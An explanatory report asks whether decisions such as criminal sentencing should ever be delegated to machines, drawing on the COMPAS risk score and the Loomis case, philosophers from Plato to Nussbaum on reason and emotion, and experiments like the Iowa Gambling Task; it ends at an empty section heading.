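# Should some decisions never be handed to machines? Reason, emotion and the limits of automated judgment

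## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Handing a decision to a machine means letting its output take effect unless someone intervenes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes state agencies that already rely on machine-learning tools in matters ranging from welfare and employment to bail. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists hold that certain decisions should stay with people however well machines come to perform. Their usual examples are sentencing a defendant and killing an enemy in war. Others answer that a decision should go to whoever or whatever makes it best. The title of philosopher James Moor's 1979 paper, *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, asks the question directly. The question is rooted in a much older dispute over whether emotion corrupts judgment or forms part of it.

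Courts already use machines to varying degrees. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira describes a range from tools that summarise evidence to systems that recommend sentences and draft judgments, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). Northwestern University researchers surveyed 112 American judges and found that 60% had used at least one AI tool, though only a little over 22% used one weekly or daily, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). A system that Shenzhen's courts launched in June 2024 has assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to the Chinese business news report *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (第一财经, 2026).

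### Three courts and one score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant's file and interview answers with data on a larger group and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools, and imposed terms of four and seven years, part of each in confinement. Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, ruling that a judge may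 consider the score but that it "cannot be determinative".

Another judge might receive the same report and always impose the sentence the score points to. A court could also have no judge at the sentencing stage, where a statute would set a penalty for each score and that penalty would apply automatically unless someone appealed.

Loomis's judge delegated nothing in the strict sense, because the score had no effect until the judge gave it some weight. The court without a judge has delegated the sentence completely. The judge who always follows the score is harder to classify, because this judge formally keeps every power that Loomis's judge had, including the power to depart from the score, but in practice the score determines the sentence.

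Where a court sits on this scale depends on whether the sentence would have been different if the score had been different and everything else had stayed the same. How often the judge and the machine agree doesn't settle this, because a judge who worked through each file alone might agree with the score in every case and would have delegated nothing. When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, his judge said that the score had merely corroborated the court's findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. That claim is hard for anyone else to check. Commenting on the ruling in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, other things being equal, a high score makes a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever warnings the judge has read.

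Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of mitigating or aggravating circumstances that the tool doesn't account for. That figure gives a rough idea of how often a judge who never departed from the score would miss such circumstances. Judges departed more often than that in the first randomised field trial of a risk tool for pretrial decisions, following its recommendation 70% of the time, according to the research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*.

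### Deciding, and having the power to decide

Some people would object that the machine decides nothing even in the court without a judge, since computers are not the kind of thing that can decide. In reply, Moor first separates two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense it means only arriving at a choice, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense it also includes finding out what the options are and weighing them to make the choice. The objectors accept that computers decide in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does, but deny that they can in the broad sense.

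Moor's counterexample is Arthur Samuel's early checkers program. Samuel knew of no procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw, and he estimated that exploring every path through the game would take 10²¹ centuries. So the program looked a few moves ahead, as human players do, and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a weighted sum of terms that each represented a feature of the board. It played many games, some against itself, and used the results to adjust the weights and replace terms. It played poorly at first but later beat a champion. Moor considers this a clear case of deciding in the broad sense. The use of a polynomial doesn't rule that out, he argues, because a person could choose moves by the same arithmetic, only more slowly.

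COMPAS's maker discloses little about how it works, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct it suggest a weighted sum similar to the one in Samuel's program. Samuel's program used the sum to choose a move, whereas COMPAS only produces a score. So in the court where the score determines the sentence, the machine decides only in the narrow sense, because the people who wrote the table of penalties did the weighing once, in advance, for every future defendant. A system that read the whole file, compared the available sentences and drafted its reasons would be deciding in the broad sense.

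Moor thinks a decider need not be conscious. People choose food and clothes without knowing why they chose as they did, and drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. If people can make decisions without any awareness, then awareness is not essential to deciding. But the driver can, as Moor allows, think the manoeuvre over afterwards, so someone could still make the weaker claim that only a being capable of such reflection can decide anything.

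A last form of the objection is that people make the decisions and computers are the tools they use. Moor answers that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many people have the ability to make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. This kind of power depends on position and authority, and people can give it to a machine. Moor therefore warns that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". The warning holds even if what the machine does isn't called deciding, because a defendant sentenced by a machine still has to serve the sentence.

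A machine's power over a decision need not match its ability. The imagined court gives full power to a crude weighted sum, while a far more capable system may draft a judgment that has no force until a judge signs it. This difference mattered in a Nevada case from August 2026, in which T. Matthew Phillips sued a state judge, Mari Parlade. He alleged that she had "unlawfully delegated her official decision-making duties" by relying wholly on AI (ruling quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). Phillips argued that an order made without human judgment was not a judge's order, so judges' usual immunity from lawsuits did not apply. The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, disagreed. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that the order was a ruling in a pending case, which is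 a normal part of a judge's work, and so was covered by immunity even if AI had produced it. Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may use it in this way.

Shenzhen's courts follow a similar principle, that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. This establishes who is responsible for the ruling, but not how much of the weighing the judge did. A US federal appeals court has asked for more than a judge's signature. In an opinion reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026), the court quotes a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

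### Calculation and judgment

That phrase implies that judgment differs from what a risk tool does. In this report, calculation means reaching an answer by applying stated or learned procedures to represented information. Judgment means deciding what matters in a particular case, and how much, when no agreed procedure settles it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi supply a notation that helps distinguish predicting whether a defendant will reoffend from deciding the sentence. A risk tool computes a prediction *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's own prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for things the judge can notice but the tool has no record of, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* stands for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or meaningless features of the defendant's demeanour. Both predict whether the defendant will reoffend,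 and later events can prove either one wrong. A judge who passes sentence also weighs what the defendant deserves and what might deter others, and no later event can show that four years was correct and three a mistake. Moor would say that the prediction falls under clear standards and the sentence under fuzzy ones, where we mainly assess the reasons given.

Even the forecast involves a choice that can't be settled by data. A tool's raw output is a probability, and somebody has to decide whether "high risk" starts at 20% or 45%, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. A lower threshold means detaining more people who would have done no harm, while a higher one means releasing more who will go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice "a normative rather than an empirical matter". Someone makes it in all three courts, and where the score alone determines the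 sentence, they make it before the case begins and out of the defendant's sight.

Machines may still be capable of more than calculation. Calculation is defined by how something reaches an answer, and judgment by the kind of question involved. A machine that had learned from thousands of sentencing opinions might therefore calculate an answer to a question that calls for judgment, and give reasons that experienced judges found persuasive. Among other things, the two sides disagree about whether it would then be judging or only producing something that looks like judgment.

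### Limits that better machines would remove

There are two kinds of objection to letting a machine decide a criminal sentence, and both often appear in the same document. A contingent limit rules out delegation only while machines perform worse than people or cannot be checked. A principled limit would apply even if the machine decided as well as people or better.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's objections in Loomis's case were mostly contingent. It ordered that every report with a COMPAS score carry four cautions: the company had kept secret how the program weighs its factors, nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, some studies suggested that it rated too many minority offenders as high risk, and its operators would have to keep re-testing it as populations changed. A better tool or a more open company could address each of these. The justices themselves said that time might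 well remove their concerns.

Loomis also argued that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case, whereas COMPAS describes groups. Accuracy alone would not answer this objection, and the justices agreed that a sentence resting mainly on the score would raise the problem. The objection could be to the limits of current tools, since a tool with richer information would draw finer distinctions, and judges also generalise from past defendants. It could also be a demand that somebody consider the particular person being sentenced, which no improvement in the statistics would satisfy.

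Only a principled limit on machine decisions still holds as machines improve, because it does not depend on how well they perform. Someone who says "machines should not sentence, because they make more mistakes than judges" is relying on a fact about performance. Once machines make fewer mistakes than judges, the argument supports letting them sentence, since it assumes that whoever errs least should decide. But if a machine really would sentence better, a principled limit means that some people will receive worse sentences than they could have had, and its defenders need to explain what justifies that.

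*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that the trouble with computers' decisions is that they are "of a fundamentally different nature", not that they will be morally worse. A thing that has never felt pain, it argues, cannot grasp the full weight of a reason not to inflict it. This objection holds however accurate the machine becomes, but the essay grants that it would not apply to a machine that was conscious and could suffer. A limit can therefore hold regardless of performance and still depend on what machines are like. De Oliveira asks whether a court's duty to give reasons sets a structural limit on the use of AI. A good enough machine might meet that duty if it requires only a sound explanation, but no machine could if the reasons have to be those of a person who can stand behind them.

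The wording of a ban seldom shows which kind of limit motivates it. A legislature might forbid machine sentencing outright for purely contingent reasons, because today's tools are poor and case-by-case exceptions would be hard to police. Moor thought most limits were contingent and made an exception only for the choice of our basic goals and values.

### Three forms of a right to a human decision

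Many governments have put their worry as a right belonging to the person whose case it is. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, counts the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed one, and distinguishes three forms:

- a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer;
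- a right to opt out of machine decision-making in favour of a human decider;
- a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision.

A right to contest, an opt-out and an exclusion would each protect a defendant differently in the court where the score is the sentence. A right to contest lets the machine pass sentence first. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting as an attempt to alter a decision that already exists, so the defendant has to start the process. An opt-out applies earlier, but the defendant has to know about it and feel safe using it. For this reason, the White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of a 2022 blueprint for AI rights, adds that nobody should be disadvantaged for choosing a human. Both protections allow the decision to be delegated to a machine and give the individual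 a way out. Only exclusion takes the decision away from the machine whether or not the defendant objects, which makes it the natural legal form for a principled limit.

The scope of exclusion is less clear. Taken literally, it would bar even a judge from reading a score and giving it a little weight, which is roughly what Loomis asked for when he challenged any use of the risk scores at sentencing. Taken as a bar on delegation, it would rule out the court without a judge but allow the judge who always follows the score, because a human being signs every order. That judge also makes contesting harder. When a person has the final say, a defendant who wants to challenge the outcome has to find out both how the machine reached its advice and how the person used it. The ICML paper predicts that combined human and AI deciders will blur the line further, and in 2020 Huq found that no jurisdiction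 had defined the right precisely.

Emotion comes into the debate because people who want humans to keep making such decisions often say that machines have no emotions. *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* (Browning, 2025) lists empathy and legal reasoning among the "very human qualities" that a judge applies. People disagree about whether a lack of emotion is a defect or an advantage in a judge.

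## Reason and emotion in theories of judgment from Plato to Weber

Whether a judge without emotion would be better or worse than an ordinary one depends on what emotion does when people judge. If emotion disturbs judgments that reason would make better alone, a judge without it seems ideal. If emotion supplies the ends that people pursue, a judge without it can serve ends, but somebody else has to provide them. If emotion is a way of noticing what matters, a judge without it may miss facts that bear on the case. Philosophers have defended all three accounts, and most who are usually associated with one also accepted part of another.

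### Emotion as a disturbance

Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* traces the idea that reason and passion fight in the mind, and that reason should win, at least as far back as Plato's *Republic*. The best-known picture of that fight is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, which describes the soul as a charioteer driving two winged horses. In the translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1* (1914), one horse is "guided only by the word of command and by reason", while the other hardly obeys whip and spurs. At the sight of someone beautiful, the bad horse drags the team forward, and the charioteer pulls on the reins until its mouth bleeds. After many such struggles, the horse obeys him.

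But the speech that contains this image begins as a defence of passion. Socrates has just argued that a young man should prefer a suitor who is not in love, because a lover is out of his mind. He takes this back, saying that some madness is a gift from the gods and that a poet who relies on skill alone will fail. Even the bad horse is useful, since the charioteer remembers true beauty only after it has pulled him close enough to see the beloved's face.

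The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, wanted to eliminate the passions altogether. The Roman Stoic Seneca, in *On Anger*, applied this to people who judge and punish. He tells of a commander, Gnaeus Piso, who condemned a soldier for returning from leave without his companion, assuming he had murdered the man. The soldier was already baring his neck when the companion appeared. The centurion in charge stopped the execution and took the soldier back to Piso, who was angry and then found grounds to order three deaths: the soldier's because he was already under sentence, the companion's because he had caused the sentence, and the centurion's because he had disobeyed.

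Seneca adds that an angry judge reacts to things outside the case, such as a loud voice, showy clothes or a dislike of the defendant's lawyer. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, most of these would be noise. Seneca writes that a good judge "condemns wrongful deeds, but he does not hate them." He answers the objection that nobody can punish without anger by saying that the law punishes people it has never seen and cannot be angry with.

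Seneca thinks that even a wise judge has some feelings. He describes anger as developing in stages, starting with an involuntary shock, like a blush or a shiver, which reason cannot prevent. Then the mind accepts that it has been wronged and that the offender should be punished. Finally, the desire for revenge gets out of control, and the angry person wants it whether or not it is right. The wise judge feels the shock but rejects the thought that comes with it. Anger therefore requires a mind that can accept or reject a claim, which is why Seneca, in the same essay (an older translation calls it *Of Anger*), denies that animals can be angry. He also denies them human virtues. By that standard, a machine that cannot be angry is more like his animals than his wise judge, who is capable of anger but rejects it.

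Seneca's calm judge still has much to weigh. He may release a guilty man whose regret gives grounds for hope, and he punishes two men differently for the same offence if one was careless and the other malicious. Calm does not make him gentle, however. Seneca writes approvingly that reason "silently and quietly wipes out whole families root and branch" when necessary, and he lists the drowning of weak newborn children among the things people do from reason and without anger. Freedom from anger would have prevented Piso's three executions, but a calm judge can still decide to do something terrible.

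Seneca wanted reason to judge alone, but he had no theory of reasoning that a machine could follow. Thomas Hobbes supplied one in *Leviathan* (1651), where he describes reason as "nothing but reckoning", by which he means adding and subtracting the consequences of names whose meanings people have agreed on. He says lawyers add laws and facts to find out what is right and wrong in private people's actions, just as arithmeticians add numbers. But Hobbes did not expect reckoning alone to end disputes, because anyone can make a mistake in a sum and each side trusts its own. The parties therefore have to choose an arbitrator and agree to accept the arbitrator's decision. In Moor's terms, an arbitrator who is skilled at reckoning has the ability to decide but gets the power to do so from the parties' agreement.

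Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, a lawyer by training as well as a mathematician, hoped to settle disputes without an arbitrator. In papers from the 1670s and 1680s he proposed a language whose symbols would stand for the simplest concepts, with rules for combining them, so that a mistake in reasoning would show up as a mistake in calculation. Two philosophers who disagreed could then pick up their pens and say "let us calculate". If they had too little information to be certain, they would calculate which answer was more probable. Leibniz never completed the language. Even if he had, its users would have had to agree on what to put into it, and in a sentencing the two sides often disagree about that, for instance about how much remorse should count against the gravity of the crime.

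Immanuel Kant's objection to emotion concerned motives. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he contrasts duty with inclination, a person's habitual desires, including the desire to help others. He imagines a kind man who loses his sympathy through grief but goes on helping people only because he ought to. Kant thinks the man's actions now have a moral worth they lacked when he enjoyed them, because a person who acts from inclination does right only when the inclination happens to favour the right act. A judge who shows mercy because a defendant is likeable would be acting from inclination. Kant writes that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations.

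This is a weaker argument for a machine judge than it first seems, because something without motives cannot act from inclination or from duty. Kant also thought that people need certain feelings to be moral at all. He argues that respect for the moral law is itself a feeling, though one that reason produces. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he calls a person with no moral feeling "morally dead" and says that people should cultivate their sympathy by not avoiding sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because sympathy can prompt actions that the thought of duty alone might not. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he points out that a rule for applying rules would need a further rule for applying it. A judge may therefore know many legal rules and still misapply them, because judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn as a set of instructions.

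In the early twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber described institutions that try to keep emotion out of decisions. *Bureaucracy* analyses the modern office, which works from written files and general rules that officials can learn. Its staff owe their loyalty to impersonal purposes instead of to a lord. An agency regulates the matters under its authority through general rules instead of a separate command for each case, whereas under older forms of rule people depended on privileges and favours. Weber's ideal official works *sine ira et studio*, without anger or partiality. In his view, bureaucracy becomes more perfect the more completely it excludes "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements which escape calculation".

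Weber compared this arrangement to a machine, saying in a speech excerpted in *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909* that no machinery in the world "works so precisely as does this human machine". He also discussed the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in the documents and the fee and gives out a verdict, with reasons read off from the legal code. He observed that lawyers angrily rejected this idea, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic system of justice would come close to it.

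The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) explains that Weber's model is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified concept for analysing real organisations. He was not recommending it, and he disliked much of what he described. *Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization* records his complaint in the 1909 debate that rational calculation was turning every worker into "a small cog in this machine". He also saw that people who demand justice for a particular person will come into conflict with an administration that follows rules. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he said that officials should administer impartially, while politicians have to take a stand and need passion to do it. Impartial administration therefore still depends on someone who cares about its purpose.

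### Emotion as the source of ends

David Hume had found a similar division of labour inside every human action. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues that reason alone can neither move anyone to act nor oppose a passion. By "passion" he means desires as well as emotions. The argument has six steps:

1. There are two kinds of reasoning: demonstration, which compares ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning, which uses experience to find causes and effects.
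2. Demonstration alone moves nobody. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will settle a debt, and the wish to settle it does not come from the arithmetic.
3. Probable reasoning alone moves nobody either. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who is indifferent to both.
4. So reason alone cannot produce an action.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and anything that could supply such an impulse could also produce an action by itself.
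6. So reason alone cannot hold back a passion.

Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He supports this with a separate argument about truth. A belief can be false because it represents how things are, but anger, like thirst, represents nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. People may loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that won't work, but the mistake is then in the belief. Hume accepts that, on this view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger is not reasoning badly.

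On Hume's account, a machine can be excellent at finding means, but its ends have to come from elsewhere. Samuel's checkers program searched for ways to win because Samuel had made winning its goal. A risk tool like COMPAS does what Hume calls probable reasoning, and its score motivates people to imprison or release a defendant only if they care about crime or liberty.

It is less clear whether this distinguishes machines from people. Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, says that without pleasure and pain human beings would be largely incapable of desire or action. If so, a machine that feels neither would have no ends of its own. But if any lasting state that steers behaviour counted as a desire, a machine's goal would qualify, even though a programmer put it there. Hume describes benevolence, resentment and the love of life as instincts "originally implanted in our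 natures", so people did not choose those either.

Hume extends the argument to morality in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He argues that moral opinions lead people to act, which reason alone cannot do, so they cannot come from reason alone. His example is an oak killed by its own seedling, which grows up and overtops it. The seedling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child does to a parent, but nobody thinks the seedling wicked. The wickedness of the murder therefore cannot consist in any relation that reasoning could discover, and Hume thinks people find it only through their own disapproval. On this view, even a complete and accurate file on a murder would not give a machine anything that amounted to condemning the murder.

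The third step of the argument about action is open to challenge. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that Hume elsewhere says that beliefs about coming pleasure or pain do cause passions. His theory of causation adds to the difficulty. It holds that only experience can show what causes what, so he cannot rule out in advance that a belief might move someone. Followers of Kant also object to the conclusion. *The Philosopher Of The Passions* (Beauchamp, 2011) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Radcliffe, who reports their view that reason can examine a person's desires and work out which are consistent with rationality. If they are right, a machine that reasoned well enough might find fault with the ends it was given.

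Hume held that strength of mind consists in letting calm passions prevail over violent ones, so he was not recommending that people follow their strongest feelings. To reach a stable judgment, he says, people adopt a general point of view that others can share. They correct their feelings for distance and self-interest, much as they allow for distance when judging how large or beautiful something is. A diligent servant may inspire more affection than the Roman statesman Marcus Brutus, known only from history books, but nobody concludes that the servant has the more admirable character. What people call reason when it opposes passion is, for Hume, a "general calm determination of the passions, founded on some distant view or reflection".

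He applied this to courts. Judges "take from a poor man to give to a rich", and in any single case the humane decision might as easily break the law as keep it. But the whole system of law benefits everyone, and people come to approve of it out of sympathy with society at large. A judge who shares that concern will enforce the rule even when sympathy for the person in court inclines them against it. So although Hume makes feeling the source of law, his account allows an official like Weber's, or a machine, to apply it.

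### Emotion as a way of perceiving

Aristotle was troubled by individual cases in which a good law gives the wrong result. He argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right every time. In such a case, a judge should correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have decided if present. Aristotle calls this equity, and compares it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of a stone. In an example from his *Rhetoric*, the law punishes wounding with an iron instrument, and a man who happens to be wearing an iron ring hits someone. He has broken the law as written, but an equitable judge would not treat him as if he had used a weapon.

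A programmer could easily add an exception for rings, but nobody can list every exception beforehand, so somebody has to recognise a new one when it comes up. Aristotle thinks this takes perception trained by experience, and he treats emotion as part of being perceptive. The neurologist Antonio Damasio later pursued that idea in patients with brain damage. For Aristotle, a good person feels anger, fear and pity at the right times, towards the right people and for the right reasons. Someone who never gets angry, even with good cause, seems not to notice what is going on. Aristotle also describes the equitable person as especially ready to make allowances for others. He never says outright that equity is impossible without emotion, so a reader who wants that conclusion has to combine these passages.

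Seneca attacked this view. He reports Aristotle as saying that anger is useful as long as it serves as a soldier and not as the general. Seneca answers that if anger obeys reason, it is no longer anger, and if it disobeys, it is as useless as a soldier who ignores the signal to retreat. This argument works only because Seneca defines anger as uncontrollable, whereas Aristotle thought emotions could listen to reason as a child listens to a father.

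Aristotle did not trust emotions in every courtroom, though. In the *Rhetoric* he says that stirring jurors to anger or pity is like bending a carpenter's rule before using it, and that good laws should leave judges as little as possible to decide. Unlike the lead ruler, which bends to fit the stone, this rule is bent by the speaker to suit one side. Seneca's loud voices and showy clothes also distort judgment, so a machine that ignored them would be an improvement, unless it also missed the significance of the iron ring.

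Adam Smith tried to explain how a feeling could be impartial. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he says that people judge someone's emotion by imagining themselves in the same situation, and approve of it if they would feel the same. Since friends and enemies are biased, a fair judgment requires an imagined spectator who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. In Smith's view, a crime deserves punishment when, and only to the degree that, such a spectator would share the victim's resentment, and victims usually feel more resentment than the spectator would.

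Smith gives the example of a sentry whom an army executes for falling asleep on watch, because his carelessness endangered everyone. He accepts that the penalty may be necessary, but says a humane person has to make an effort to approve of it, while the same person wholeheartedly approves of executing an ungrateful murderer. A calculation of the lives saved might be the same for both executions, but the humane person's feelings reflect a difference in what the two men deserve. A system that accurately predicted those feelings could draw the same distinction, so the example doesn't show that whoever decides must have them.

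The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum ties emotion more closely to perception. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she adopts the Stoic idea that an emotion is a judgment about what is valuable. The Stoics thought such judgments were nearly always false, because nothing outside a person's control really matters. Nussbaum, writing about her mother's death, thinks that grief can be a correct judgment that someone of great importance is gone. She analyses compassion as the judgments that another person's suffering is serious, that the person did not deserve it, and that the person's good matters to one's own. A judge without compassion might therefore miss how heavily a prison term would fall on a particular defendant, or how little choice the defendant had.

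A common objection to Nussbaum's theory that emotions are judgments is that people go on fearing spiders they know to be harmless, which suggests that someone can have the emotion without the judgment. Her theory is also hard to use as an argument against machine judgment. If an emotion is a judgment, perhaps something could make that judgment without a racing heart or a lump in the throat, and Nussbaum does not treat any particular bodily feeling as essential. But she does hold that emotions concern how one's own life is going, so a machine with no life that could go well or badly could not have them in her sense.

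Nussbaum does not defend every emotion, since she treats emotions as judgments, which can be mistaken. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argues that disgust is a bad guide for the law. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she comes close to Seneca, arguing that the wish for payback, which she finds in nearly all anger, makes no sense because hurting the offender does not undo the harm. By her account, a judge would lose nothing without the capacity for disgust, but without compassion could know all the facts in a case file and still misjudge how much they matter.

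## What experiments show about emotion in human decisions

Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead. They seemed to know the facts about a choice but misjudge how much those facts mattered. According to the review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, such patients keep average intelligence and memory but make decisions in daily life that go against their own long-term interests. They also have weaker emotional responses than other people, and Damasio thought this was why they chose badly.

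Other researchers have found that emotion can make decisions worse, for instance when judges pass longer sentences after a football team loses. Both findings could be right if they concern different kinds of emotion. Psychologists call an emotion integral if it is about the matter being decided, like a surgeon's worry about a risky operation. They call it incidental if it carries over from something unrelated, like the same surgeon's annoyance about a parking ticket.

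### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio set out his explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) describes somatic markers as bodily states, or the brain's representations of them, that correspond to emotional reactions to possible actions. When someone considers an option that has turned out badly before, the body reacts, and the reaction steers the person away, whether or not the person notices a gut feeling. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, critics misread Damasio when they assume, as they often do, that markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

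His group tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They try to finish with as much money as possible, and nobody tells them how the decks differ or when the game will end.

Every card from two of the decks pays $100, but some cards also carry losses, which total $1,250 in every ten cards and leave a net loss of $250. Every card from the other two decks pays only $50, but the losses total $250 in every ten cards, which leaves a net gain of $250. Someone who drew all 100 cards from the decks that pay $100 would lose $2,500, more than the starting money, while someone who drew them all from the decks that pay $50 would gain $2,500.

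Healthy players gradually moved to the modest decks. Electrodes on their skin picked up slightly more sweating just before they chose from a tempting deck. Damasio's group reported in 1997 that the extra sweating began before the players could explain which decks were bad. The patients kept choosing more cards from the tempting decks and never developed the warning response, although some of them could correctly identify the bad decks.

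Maia and McClelland suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The Iowa researchers had only asked open questions about what was happening in the game and how the players felt about it. Maia and McClelland put the same questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. The questionnaire asked them to rate each deck and estimate its winnings and losses. At every stage, most of them could identify a deck that had done well so far, and they did so more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland accept that this doesn't rule out unconscious feelings, but it means that healthy people's play can be explained without them.

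They also used other experiments to question the rest of the evidence. In the original game, the tempting decks were both riskier and worse, so the sweating might have been a response to risk. When another team changed the cards so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks but still chose them.

The patients' failure has another possible explanation. One of the tempting decks pays $100 nine times in a row before the tenth card costs $1,250, so players learn to prefer it and then have to unlearn that preference. When the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients may have had trouble changing course after things went wrong, even when they knew it.

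In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that the new experiment had repeated only part of theirs, with no patients and no skin measurements. They also argued that the hypothesis is about what happens between knowing and doing. This is a fair reply, because some patients could name the bad decks and still chose them. But the results with shuffled cards suggest that patients fail to act on what they know mainly when they have to unlearn an earlier success, which is a narrower problem than having no feeling for the future.

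The dispute matters more because the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from this one game, as Dunn and Lawrence note in a critical review. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the bodily part of the theory, citing "rather overwhelming evidence" that bodily responses play no important role in producing emotions. Even if that is correct, emotion might still guide choices without bodily responses. And whatever the game measures, the patients do have trouble in daily life.

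### Moral dilemmas after brain damage

In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Damasio and their colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, to patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and to healthy people. In one type of dilemma, a person could save a group of people only by smothering a baby. The patients with ventromedial damage endorsed such acts more often than the other two groups did. They mostly answered normally when the dilemma didn't involve seriously hurting someone with one's own hands. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* finds the same pattern in later studies.

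*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to a moral dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm, whereas patients with the brain damage endorse it without such a response. Emotion therefore probably contributes to people's usual refusal to endorse the harm.

The experiments don't show whether the refusal is correct. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results, and a utilitarian with a healthy brain could give the same answer as the patients and defend it. To count that answer as a symptom of poor judgment, a researcher would have to know already that it was wrong, and moral philosophers disagree about that. The card game has a clear standard in Moor's sense, because players finish with more or less money, while the dilemmas have a fuzzy one. Because the right answer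 is disputed, a utilitarian also can't cite the patients as proof that people judge better without emotion.

A better reason to worry about the patients' judgment is that they tend to overlook intentions and judge an act mainly by its outcome. As a result, they misjudge people who try to cause harm and fail, or who cause it by accident. Most people would call this a defect in a judge, and criminal law depends heavily on the difference between malice and carelessness. But the cause may not be emotional. The review that reports this finding suggests that the patients struggle to consider anything they aren't currently perceiving, including other people's intentions.

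Patients with ventromedial damage still have emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that these patients refused unfair offers more often than other people, which cost them money and looks like excessive anger. The damage seems to blunt some emotions and make others harder to control, so these patients are a poor model of a judge who feels nothing. The same review notes that the money in such games was real, whereas people who answered dilemmas didn't have to act on their answers.

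Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain best known for its role in memory, can shift moral answers in the opposite direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients with this damage. These patients approved less often than healthy people of sacrificing one person to save several, and their skin responses were stronger. This supports the link between emotional arousal and refusal, but it doesn't show which group of patients was right.

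### Football results and juvenile sentences

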